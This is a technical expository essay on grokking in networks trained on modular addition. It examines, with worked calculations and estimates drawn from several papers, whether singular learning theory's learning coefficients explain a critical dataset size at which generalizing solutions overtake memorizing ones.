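# Memorizing and generalizing solutions as competing phases: learning coefficients and the critical dataset size for grokking

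## Grokking and the learning coefficient

Grokking is a delayed jump in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples, long after the network has fit its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic and named the effect in *Grokking*. One explanation starts from the fact that such a network can fit its training examples either by storing the answers one at a time or by computing the rule behind them. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives each way of fitting a number that measures its complexity. One can compare the two numbers to try to work out how much training data it takes before the network computes the rule instead of storing the answers.

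### Modular addition and the delay

The standard task is addition modulo a prime p. The network is given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. The sums fill a table of p² cells (9,409 for p = 97), each holding one of p possible answers. An experimenter picks N cells at random as the training set and keeps the rest for testing; N/p² is the training fraction. Power and colleagues liken the task to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the filled cells have to determine the blanks.

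Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so nothing in the input shows that 14 comes after 13. The network must learn from the cells whatever structure the numbers have.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network had roughly 400,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, far more than the table has cells. Accuracy on the training cells came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the held-out cells barely moved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, measures the delay as the ratio of the two step counts, about 1,000 in this run.

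The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also used a table for combining the 120 reorderings of five objects. When they trained on 25 to 30% of that table, each further 1% of data they removed raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rise almost together, so there is little delay. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized the training data but did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

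Other groups have reproduced the effect with addition itself. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30% of the table for p = 113, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. Their networks grokked consistently, but this doesn't always happen. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks on 40% of the table for p = 53, and only 168 of them grokked.

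*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation between two researchers, Kaarel and Dmitry, distinguishes two senses of "grokking". The broad sense covers any sudden rise in test accuracy, while the narrow sense requires the rise to come long after the network has fit its training set. Dmitry prefers the broad sense, viewing the learning of a generalizing mechanism as the same kind of event whether it comes before or after the network has finished memorizing. In most of the network designs Dmitry had studied, the rise came well before training accuracy passed 50%. Power and colleagues introduced the narrow sense, which better suits the question of competing solutions because the network already has one way of fitting the data during the delay and then moves to another.

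### Two solutions with the same training accuracy

A memorizing solution is a setting of the parameters that fits the training examples individually and fails on unseen ones. In a simple picture, each stored pair has its own hidden unit, which responds only to that pair and raises the score of its answer. No unit responds to a pair outside the training set, so the network is right about one time in p. Real networks are less tidy, but they also need additional structure for each additional example.

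A generalizing solution computes the rule, so it uses the same parameters for every cell of the table. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the input layer maps each number to a point on a circle for each of a handful of frequencies. Later layers use trigonometric identities to add the two numbers' angles at each frequency, and the output gives the highest score to the answer whose angles match the sums.

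The memorizing and generalizing solutions both get every training example right, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. They could be compared by circuit efficiency, which measures how large an output each mechanism produces for a given size of parameters. Singular learning theory instead compares how much of parameter space each solution occupies.

### How the learning coefficient measures room

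The loss L(w) of a parameter setting w is the average penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, and training consists of lowering it. Suppose w* is a minimum of the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all the settings near w* whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than some tolerance ε, and write V(ε) for their volume. As ε shrinks, so does the volume. Watanabe found the general form of this shrinkage, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighborhood of a single solution:

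V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, often called the "local learning coefficient" in the literature. The constant c is positive, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is usually of minor importance. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the parameters takes λ more bits. A solution with a higher λ has fewer nearby settings that do almost as well, so it needs more precise tuning.

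An ordinary minimum is shaped like a bowl. With d parameters, its loss is a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d², where every coefficient is positive. The settings with loss below ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction i is √(ε/aᵢ). Multiplying the d half-widths gives a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Larger coefficients make the bowl steeper and reduce c, but they don't change λ, so λ is the same for all bowl-shaped minima of a given model.

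Neural networks are different because many changes to their parameters don't affect the output. For example, a ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, passes positive inputs through and blocks negative ones, so doubling the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's function unchanged. Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular, which gives the theory its name, and their minima have flat directions that a bowl lacks.

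The loss L = x²y² shows the effect with only two parameters. It arises when a network multiplies its input first by x and then by y, and the correct output is always zero. If x is zero then y can take any value, and the reverse, so the minimum is a pair of crossing lines. To find the volume, keep x and y between −1 and 1 and write δ for √ε. The condition L < ε becomes |xy| < δ. In the quadrant where both are positive, this region has two parts:

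- the strip where x is below δ and any y will do, with area δ;
- the area under the curve y = δ/x from x = δ to x = 1, which is δ ln(1/δ).

Adding up the four quadrants gives

V(ε) = 4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)) = 4√ε + 2√ε ln(1/ε).

For small ε the last term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The bowl x² + y² has V(ε) = πε, so λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, V(ε) is about 0.0003 for the bowl and about 0.22 for the crossed valley, some 700 times as large, although both losses have two parameters. Flatter valleys have an even lower λ. Lau and colleagues give the example of x²y⁴, which has λ = 1/4.

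It is tempting to conclude that a rule one can write in a line must have a lower λ than a long list of stored answers. Lau and colleagues show that this does not follow. They construct a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model is the lookup table. Small changes in w hardly affect it there, since the squared error grows only as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16. At w = 1 the model is the identity function, the error grows quadratically, and λ is 1/2. For this model the lookup table is the less complex solution by a factor of eight. Lau and colleagues grant that the example feels contrived, and they suspect that real networks behave more sensibly. Still, λ measures how hard a function is for a particular network to implement, and the comparison between storing and computing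 has to be made network by network, through a calculation or through an estimate from sampled parameters.

### Free energy and the preferred phase

Bayesian statistics connects this notion of room to a preference between solutions. The prior is a distribution of plausibility over parameter settings before any data come in. After n examples, the posterior gives each setting w a weight proportional to its prior weight times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) divide the parameter space into regions called phases, each around one kind of solution. The total weight of a phase is the integral of this product over its region, and the phase's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral.

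A rough estimate of the integral shows where λ comes in. Let L* be the lowest loss in the phase. Settings whose loss exceeds L* by much more than 1/n contribute next to nothing, because the exponential crushes them. Settings within about 1/n of L* each contribute roughly exp(−nL*), and together they occupy the volume V(1/n), which is close to n^(−λ). The integral is therefore about exp(−nL*) · n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives

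F ≈ nL* + λ log n.

The logarithm is natural. The formula omits a log log n term, which comes from the multiplicity, and a constant that depends partly on the prior.

Each phase's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy, so modest differences in free energy produce very unequal shares. A gap of 5 gives odds of about 150 to 1, and a gap of 10 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. Free energies are often in the tens or hundreds, so the phase with the lowest free energy usually holds nearly all of the weight. Another phase has a noticeable share only if its free energy is within a few units of the lowest.

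Suppose two phases have coefficients that do not depend on n. Phase A has λ = 10, and phase B has λ = 30 and a loss lower by 0.01. Phase B's loss term is then lower than A's by 0.01n, and its complexity term is higher by 20 ln n. These differences are equal when n is about 19,800.

| n | B's saving on loss, 0.01n | B's extra cost, 20 ln n | Phase with lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138.2 | A |
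| 10,000 | 100 | 184.2 | A |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197.0 | A |
| 20,500 | 205 | 198.6 | B |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216.4 | B |

At 19,000 examples the odds are about 1,100 to 1 for A, and at 20,500 they are about 600 to 1 for B. Both free energies change smoothly, but nearly all the posterior weight moves from A to B within a narrow range of n, which is called a Bayesian phase transition. Ignoring the constants, Chen and colleagues find that the two free energies are equal when n/log n equals −Δλ/ΔL, where Δλ and ΔL are the changes in learning coefficient and loss from the old phase to the new one. If the new phase has the lower loss, the free energies cross only if it also has the higher λ.

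Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a network small enough to work out by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. One of its solutions arranges the weights as a regular pentagon and ignores the sixth input, while another uses a hexagon.

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

With an estimate of the prior's contribution included, the formula predicts the transition at n = 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the posterior at a range of n and saw the hexagon become dominant between 600 and 700. This is good agreement for a formula justified only as n goes to infinity. Without the constant term for the prior, the same coefficients would put the transition near 445.

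In this standard case, more data favors the more complex phase, which has the lower loss, because n eventually outgrows any multiple of log n.

### The claim about grokking

For grokking, the claim is instead that more data favors the less complex solution. Memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training set, so their training losses are both close to zero, and the comparison depends mainly on the difference between their learning coefficients (λ), multiplied by log n. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* to describe grokking in small networks as a move from a memorizing region with a higher λ to a generalizing region with a lower one.

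If the learning coefficients are fixed, however, the comparison gives no critical dataset size. If we ignore the constants, the solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy at every n above 1. The preferred solution can switch as the training set grows only if at least one of the two coefficients changes with the training set.

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the learning coefficient λ for networks that had learned addition modulo p and for networks trained on random tables, which contain no rule to learn. The estimates for the addition networks grew in proportion to p. Those for the random tables were close to the number of examples the network had memorized, at least for small tables. The random-table result fits an idea that Kaarel and Dmitry describe as folklore, that each memorized example uses up about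 one effective dimension.

"More data" can refer to an increase in either n or N. In the free-energy formula, n is the number of independent draws and can grow without limit, while N is the number of distinct cells of the table and cannot exceed p². Neither measures training time. Grokking happens while the training set stays fixed, so Cullen and colleagues treat which solution the posterior favors separately from when training moves from one solution to the other.

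The argument for a critical dataset size rests on two premises: the λ of a memorizing solution grows with N, because each new example has to be stored, and the λ of the generalizing solution stays constant, because the rule does not change with the number of examples. The conclusion is that the memorizing solution has the lower free energy when N is small, and the generalizing solution has the lower free energy above some critical N.

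## What the learning coefficient of a memorizing solution means

The premise that the λ of a memorizing solution grows with N does not fit the usual definition. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) defines λ for a given statistical model, prior, and true distribution that generates the data, without reference to sample size. In the standard theory, λ stays fixed as n goes to infinity, so it can depend on the training set only if the true distribution is defined in terms of that set.

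### Two choices of true distribution

In the full-task reading, each draw picks one of the p² cells at random and gives its correct answer. Draws can repeat, so 9,409 draws from the table for p = 97 cover only about 5,950 distinct cells on average. Lau and colleagues define λ at a local minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over the true distribution. A memorizing solution is usually not such a minimum, because small changes that improve its answers on unseen cells lower the population loss.

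Even if we assign the memorizing solution a learning coefficient, it hardly matters. Suppose p = 113 and a network has stored 30% of the table and gives all 113 answers equal probability on the rest. Its population loss is 0.7 × ln 113, or about 3.31, so its loss term exceeds the rule's by about 3,310 after 1,000 fresh draws and by about 33,100 after 10,000. To offset this, its λ would have to be lower than the rule's by about 480 at 1,000 draws and 3,600 at 10,000, whereas in the grokking argument it is higher. In the full-task reading, then, the memorizing solution is disfavored because its answers are wrong, not because its λ grows.

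The free-energy formula compares fixed regions, but the phase would change with n if the stored set grew with the draws so that the network always fit everything it had seen.

In the training-set reading, the true distribution is uniform over the N training cells. Unseen cells have probability zero, so wrong answers on them don't add to the loss, and both solutions reach a loss near zero. Each N defines a different true distribution, so λ can depend on N. Cullen and colleagues adopt this reading when they apply the theory to the loss landscape of a fixed dataset. It is the only one of the two readings that yields the argument for a critical dataset size.

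N sets how many conditions the parameters must satisfy, and n sets how strictly. An ordinary Bayesian posterior has n = N, which counts each training cell once. If n = 10N, each cell counts ten times, so the penalty for excess loss is ten times as large. The definition of λ keeps N fixed and sends n to infinity.

### The complexity term when λ grows with N

When λ is fixed, the loss term eventually outgrows λ log n. Suppose instead that λ = κN for some constant κ, and that n = N. The free energy becomes

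F ≈ NL* + κN ln N,

so each example costs L* + κ ln N. The loss per example does not change with N, but the complexity per example now rises.

The informal estimate of one effective dimension per stored example corresponds to κ = 1/2, since the effective dimension is 2λ. For 30% of the table at p = 113, N is 3,831 and the penalty for storage is ½ ln 3,831, or about 4.13 per example. A network that gives every answer equal probability has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73 per example, so by this formula storing is only slightly better than guessing.

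When the answers are arbitrary, memorizing them cannot give a lower free energy on average than guessing. For N fixed inputs, there are p^N ways to fill in the answers, and the probabilities that any parameter setting assigns to these fillings add up to 1. Averaging over the prior preserves that sum, so the integral inside the free energy averages p^(−N) over all the fillings. Its negative logarithm is therefore at least N ln p on average. A solution that only memorizes treats the real table like a random one, so its free energy should be about the same for both. For N = 3,831, the lower bound is about 18,100, while the formula with κ = 1/2 gives about 15,800.

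The missing 2,300 must come from the terms the formula leaves out. In the standard theory, these terms are constant or grow more slowly than log n. Here they grow in proportion to N, so one cannot drop them when comparing training sets of different sizes.

### Why the two coefficients tie at small N

Calculating λ for the training-set reading raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the loss is squared error and the network has c outputs per example. For modular addition, c is usually p, with one output for each possible answer. Fitting N examples then means matching Nc numbers.

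The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of these Nc numbers with respect to the d parameters. Near a zero-loss solution, a small parameter change δ alters the outputs by about Jδ and raises the loss by about |Jδ|²/N. If J has rank r, the loss rises quadratically in r independent directions. If the rank is also the same at nearby points, the zero-loss set is smooth and the loss stays at zero along the other d − r directions. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = r/2. Cullen and colleagues prove results of this kind for a network linearized around its starting parameters, and for models that become regular after a change of coordinates.

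A matrix with Nc rows has rank at most Nc, so λ is at most Nc/2 for both the memorizing and generalizing solutions.

The condition on nearby points matters because the Jacobian is zero where the two lines in x²y² cross, but λ is 1/2 there. However, *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a paper on the dynamics of gradient descent, notes that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the coefficients at its points, so enlarging the region cannot raise it. A phase with at least one smooth zero-loss point inside it therefore has a coefficient of at most Nc/2.

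The bound is a useful check on published formulas. Cullen and colleagues derive a coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2 for a generalizing network with K hidden units and quadratic activations. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, sizes they use in their experiments, the formula gives 80,896. The full table has 53² cells with 53 outputs each, so the bound is 53³/2, or about 74,400, which is lower than the formula's value. The formula counts changes to the network's coefficients that would affect the output on general inputs but not on any cell of the table. Cullen and colleagues present it as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. The formula also does not contain N, so it cannot show how the learning coefficient depends on the training set.

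The learning coefficient of the generalizing solution also depends on N. With only a few examples, a network that computes the rule can change its parameters in many ways that keep its training outputs the same but make its answers wrong on other inputs. Each new example rules out some of these changes, so the rank rises until further examples add no new constraints.

A small model shows the whole pattern. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and let the correct answer be x². The model adds two parts:

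- a polynomial q₀ + q₁x + q₂x²;
- a separate storage unit for each x, with output sₓ · max(0, tₓ).

The rule solution sets q₂ = 1 and the other two coefficients to zero, and makes every tₓ negative. This turns all storage units off, and small parameter changes do not turn them on. Only the three polynomial coefficients then affect the outputs, so the rank is N for N ≤ 3 and 3 for larger N.

The memorizing solution sets the polynomial to zero. For each training number x, it makes tₓ positive and sₓtₓ equal to x². It leaves the other storage units off, so it outputs 0 for every unseen number. Each training output has its own adjustable unit, so the rank is always N.

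| N | λ of the rule solution | λ of the memorizing solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 25 |

The two solutions have equal coefficients up to N = 3, and the rule has the lower one after that. The memorizing solution never has the lower coefficient, so exact values of λ do not produce the crossing that the argument depends on. This follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem about grokking. It also applies to a larger network whenever the training outputs can vary independently around both solutions, and the tie then lasts until the rule's Jacobian stops gaining rank as N increases.

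Something else must favor memorizing at small N. One candidate is the number of solutions of each kind. If a network has 1,000 interchangeable hidden units and stores each example in its own unit, it can place three examples in 997,002,000 ways. Together, these placements lower the free energy of memorizing by the natural log of that number, about 20.7, whatever n is. The generalizing solution can also be rearranged, and the steepness of the loss valley around each solution also affects the constant term. If the constant terms favor memorizing overall, the generalizing solution has the lower free energy only once its advantage in λ log n exceeds the difference in constant terms, so the critical size depends on both.

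The other candidate is complexity at a finite resolution. Two solutions can have the same number of curved directions but differ greatly in how strongly those directions curve. The exact λ does not capture this difference because it describes the limit of zero tolerance, which a posterior with n = N never reaches.

### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum

Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. If the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by g, the loss on that example is ln(1 + (p − 1)e^(−g)). For p = 113, this is about 0.005 at g = 10 and about 0.0000002 at g = 20. Doubling the output weights doubles g, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and no finite weights minimize it. This is true of both memorizing and generalizing solutions.

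λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, so it does not apply when there is none. The assumptions that Lau and colleagues take from Watanabe also exclude this case, because they require a bounded parameter space and a model that assigns zero probability to exactly the same outcomes as the true distribution. In a table with one correct answer per cell, the wrong answers have zero probability, but a network with finite scores always gives them positive probability.

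Each of the obvious repairs changes the coefficient:

- Capping the size of the weights creates a minimum, but it lies on the boundary of the allowed region. The loss rises linearly as one moves inward from there, and a linear direction adds 1 to λ instead of 1/2.
- A fixed prior that favors small weights gives a finite best setting for each n. As n grows, the data outweigh the prior and the best setting drifts outward without limit.
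- Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, can be part of the loss that n multiplies. The minimum then stays put, but the penalty bends the directions that used to be flat. If the result curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2 for both solutions, and they tie again.

When Lau and colleagues studied image networks trained with weight decay, they left the weight decay penalty out of the loss they used to estimate λ. This keeps the flat directions flat. However, training with the penalty stops at a point that may not be a minimum of the loss without it.

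Kaarel raises a related doubt, suggesting that memorizing solutions may not be basins at all once the loss includes a regularization term. Dmitry replies that each memorized example makes a small dip in the loss, on the order of one over the number of examples, and he loosely calls this a basin even where it is not a local minimum. Without a local minimum, a memorizing solution can still be a phase in the sense of a region with posterior weight, but a learning coefficient defined at an exact minimum does not apply to it.

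### How sampling produces an estimate

In practice, researchers estimate λ by measuring how much the loss rises when they shake a trained network's parameters in a controlled way. The method of Lau and colleagues uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches with added random noise. It has five steps:

1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch of training examples.
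3. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient, multiplied by nβ, together with a pull back toward w* of strength γ and some Gaussian noise.
4. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times, discarding the early part of the run until the loss levels off.
5. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

With small steps, the parameters w visited in the long run follow a distribution proportional to

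exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to e is proportional to e^(λ−1). The sampler weights this by exp(−nβe), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. When the multiplicity m is above 1, Cullen and colleagues show that the estimate falls below λ by about (m − 1)/log(nβ), which goes to zero very slowly as nβ grows.

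The number β is an inverse temperature, so a lower β lets the sampler move to higher losses. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe had shown that at this value the average of nLₙ matches the leading terms of the free energy. For n = 10,000, nβ is then about 1,086. Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that a constant multiple of 1/log n is also valid, and that researchers often choose one because the sampler behaves better. The pull γ replaces a sharp boundary around w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this substitution leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable γ.

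They tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices and have no nonlinear units. These are among the few deep networks whose λ is known from theory. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. A network of the same design generated the targets in that test, so an exact minimum existed. They had no true value of λ for ResNet18, an image network, and relied only on differences between estimates made with the same settings.

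Lau and colleagues find that the accuracy of the estimate depends most on the sampler's step size. If the step size is too small, the sampler does not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run diverge. Estimates can also be negative, although λ cannot. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the method to networks trained to satisfy differential equations, explains that this happens when the sampler finds a substantial region with lower loss than w*, which means w* was not a minimum. A stronger pull toward w* prevents this, but Lau and colleagues warn that if the pull is too strong, the loss has too little effect on the sampler. They recommend setting γ, the strength of the pull, between 1 and 10.

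Cullen and colleagues varied only γ and the step size for a single trained model, and the estimates of its learning coefficient changed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult, and that estimates can be compared with each other only when the settings are the same.

### What a finite temperature can separate

The effect of γ is easy to calculate for a bowl. Suppose that the excess loss is ½Σhᵢδᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i and δᵢ is the displacement. Under the sampler, δᵢ has variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). Putting this into the estimator gives

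λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ).

A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is well below that. The estimate approaches half the rank only as nβ/γ goes to infinity. When nβ/γ is finite, the estimate is closer to half the number of directions with curvature above γ/(nβ).

Consider two imaginary solutions that each have 100 curved directions, so that both have an exact λ of 50. In the memorizing solution, every direction has curvature 1. In the rule solution, 10 directions have curvature 10 and the other 90 have curvature 0.0001. With n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, the formula gives the following estimates:

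| γ | λ̂, memorizing | λ̂, rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 45.8 | 5.0 |

At γ = 1 the estimates differ by a factor of five, although the exact coefficients are equal. The difference reflects a real property of the posterior, which leaves the rule solution much more room at this resolution. But the size of the gap depends on the settings, and the estimate for the rule varies ninefold with γ alone. An estimate should therefore be reported with its temperature and pull.

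Heat capacity in physics behaves similarly, since a degree of freedom contributes to it only at some temperatures. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) works out a statistical version for parameters that can take only discrete values. Such a parameter counts fully when the sample is large enough to constrain it but too small to distinguish neighboring values, and it stops counting once there is enough data to distinguish them.

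Chen and Murfet develop the idea of resolution for models of sequences such as text. They break the data distribution into patterns, from dominant to faint, and show that, under certain assumptions, removing the faint ones barely changes λ̂. They interpret λ̂ as describing a coarsened version of the true distribution, with the inverse temperature setting how coarse it is. This would explain why estimates can be stable even when w* is not an exact minimum. However, the theorem applies only when γ exceeds nβ times a bound on the steepest curvature. In the formula for a bowl, each direction then contributes less than 1/4, when its exact value is 1/2. The theorem therefore supports the general picture but does not cover settings in which λ̂ is close to λ.

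Resolution also complicates measuring how λ̂ grows with the training set. If n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n, then nβ rises from about 145 at N = 1,000 to about 482 at N = 4,000. With γ = 1, a direction of curvature 0.001 contributes 0.06 to the estimate at the smaller size and 0.16 at the larger one. The estimate would therefore rise even if the landscape had not changed, so isolating the effect of N requires holding nβ and γ fixed.

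## The cost of memorizing and of the rule in modular addition

Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated λ for networks of the same design, some of which had learned addition and others of which had memorized random tables. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ for both kinds of solution in a simpler network. Neither group varied N while holding p fixed, so their results test the two premises only indirectly. They do show roughly how large λ is for each kind of solution and how much it depends on the network.

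### Estimates for networks that learned the rule

In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks, an input layer turns each of the two numbers into a vector. Two separate matrices map these vectors to a hidden layer, which adds the results and applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. A final matrix produces one score for each of the p possible answers. The networks had about 500 to 8,000 neurons.

They trained addition networks for five primes, the largest being 53, and averaged λ̂ over five runs for each prime. The estimates grew roughly linearly with p, at about 8p. In theory, the smallest circuit that solves the task in this design has an effective dimension of 4p. A simple count for a circuit that uses one frequency gives the same figure, because placing p numbers on a plane takes 2p coordinates and reading p answers off the plane takes another 2p weights.

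The comparison between the measured 8p and the theoretical 4p depends on which convention the measured value follows. Panickssery and Vaintrob define the learning coefficient as the number d in V(ε) ∝ ε^(d/2), so their d is 2λ. The sampling method returns λ, but their write-up does not state whether they doubled its output. If they did, the networks have an effective dimension of 8p, twice the theoretical value. If they did not, the effective dimension is 16p, four times the theoretical value. Their code would show which is correct. The ratio between the coefficients of the addition networks and the random-table networks is the same either way, provided they treated both alike.

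Even a factor of two is larger than the estimator's error in a comparable case where λ is known. Lakkapragada applied the estimator to linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs. In theory, λ for these networks is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², which is 11 to 13% too low across the range. The networks for modular addition are harder to sample, but an error of this size would not turn 4p into 8p.

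Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the sampler was exploring parameter settings in which at least two circuits work. All their networks had learned at least four circuits, each with its own frequency. For p = 53 the number ranged from four to seven, yet the learning coefficient estimates differed by only about 10%. Counting the curved directions of the loss would instead give zero if one circuit is enough for a low loss, because no single circuit's directions would matter. The count would grow with the number of circuits if every circuit mattered.

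They explain the near-constant estimates with the geometry of the crossed valley x²y². If any one of several circuits is enough, the loss is zero wherever at least one of them is intact, just as x²y² is zero wherever x or y is zero. The crossing has λ = 1/2, the same as either line by itself, and multiplying by a third factor z² leaves λ at 1/2, so extra circuits don't raise it.

This explanation does not carry over to the case where two circuits must be intact. Take three circuits with one dimension each. The idealized loss that Panickssery and Vaintrob propose is then

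x²y² + y²z² + x²z²,

which vanishes when at least two of the three variables are zero. Where exactly two are zero, λ is 1, twice the value for a single circuit. Where all three are zero, a calculation of the volume gives λ = 3/4. For c circuits of equal size, the coefficient at the common point is c/(c − 1) times that of a single circuit: 1.33 times for four circuits and 1.17 times for seven. The idealized loss thus predicts that the number of circuits matters little, which roughly fits the measurements, but it does not produce a factor of two.

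Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the independence to hold only for moderate regularization. They expect λ̂ to grow in proportion to the number of circuits when a strong penalty on the weights makes the circuits small, and the estimate to break down when the penalty is very weak.

### Estimates for networks that memorized

To measure memorizing by itself, Panickssery and Vaintrob filled tables with random answers, with the only constraint that (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer. They trained networks of the same design on 80% of each table. The table size p doesn't have to be prime here, so they used multiples of 5 up to 40.

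For p from 5 to 25, λ̂ was almost exactly 0.8p², the number of examples the networks had stored, plus a constant offset. Each additional example therefore raised the estimate by about one. The ranges of p for the addition networks and the random tables overlap only between 23 and 25. At p = 23, the fits give about 184 for the rule and 423 for memorizing, leaving out the offset. The estimate for the rule is therefore lower by a factor of about two for networks of this design and tables of this size.

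The result is weaker evidence for the premise that λ grows with N. Between p = 5 and p = 25, N rose from 20 to 500, but the number of possible answers also rose from 5 to 25, and the number of parameters rose in proportion to p. If λ for memorizing were 0.8p² regardless of how many cells of the table the network had seen, it would fit the measurements equally well. The estimate for the rule has the same problem, because it grew in proportion to p while N was also growing. This is consistent with a λ that does not depend on N at fixed p, but does not show it. Separating the effects of p and N would require fixing p, the network, and the sampler settings, and varying only the fraction of the table used for training.

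The random tables also contain one regularity, which is that each cell has the same value as its mirror image. If the training cells are drawn without regard to this symmetry, 80% of a table with p = 25 is 500 cells but only about 308 distinct facts, because most of the cells drawn appear with their mirror image. A network that used the symmetry would have fewer facts to store, and the estimate would be about 1.6 per fact. The design does not force the network to use it, since the two inputs pass through separate matrices.

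The quadratic fit became worse above p = 25. A network needs enough parameters to store the whole training set, but that set grows as p², while the number of parameters grew only in proportion to p. The loss no longer came close to zero, and Panickssery and Vaintrob trust these estimates less. They believe larger networks would restore the fit but did not test this.

The estimates are also far below the upper bound on λ. With 500 examples and 25 outputs each, the Jacobian-rank bound is 6,250, more than twelve times the estimate. Part of the gap may arise because weakly curved directions contribute little to the estimate at a finite noise level.

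Lakkapragada's experiments with polynomials show how large this effect can be. A polynomial with d free coefficients should have λ = d/2, but the estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada attributes this to different coefficients giving the same function on the interval, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. Limited data and limited resolution are more likely causes. The 500 data points can constrain at most 500 coefficients, while the degree went up to about 1,000. When x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so its coefficient barely affects the loss.

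Panickssery and Vaintrob list further reasons for caution. The table is finite and its answers are fixed, whereas the theory describes ever-larger samples. Modular addition is unusually symmetric, so the results may not extend to other tasks. Watanabe's results assume few outputs and many samples, but here there are p outputs and at most p² distinct inputs.

### Why storing an example might cost one unit

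Vaintrob models a network as a bucket of circuits, and applies this model to sampling in *Memorization-generalization in practice*. Each circuit has a complexity, which is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that random parameters would implement it, and lowers the log of the loss by some amount. A circuit's learning coefficient is its complexity divided by this reduction. This agrees with the volume law, where λ is the extra complexity needed to lower the log of the loss by one unit.

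Suppose N examples contribute equally to the loss. Memorizing one of them removes 1/N of the loss, so the log of the loss falls by about 1/N. If memorizing an example adds one unit of complexity, the ratio of added complexity to the drop in the log of the loss is about N. A circuit that computes the rule adds complexity proportional to p, but it improves the answers for every example and lowers the log of the loss by an amount that does not depend on N. Its ratio is therefore proportional to p.

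| Circuit | Complexity | Fall in the log of the loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored example | about 1 | about 1/N | about N |
| One rule circuit | proportional to p | roughly constant | proportional to p |
| Two rule circuits | twice as much | twice as much | unchanged |

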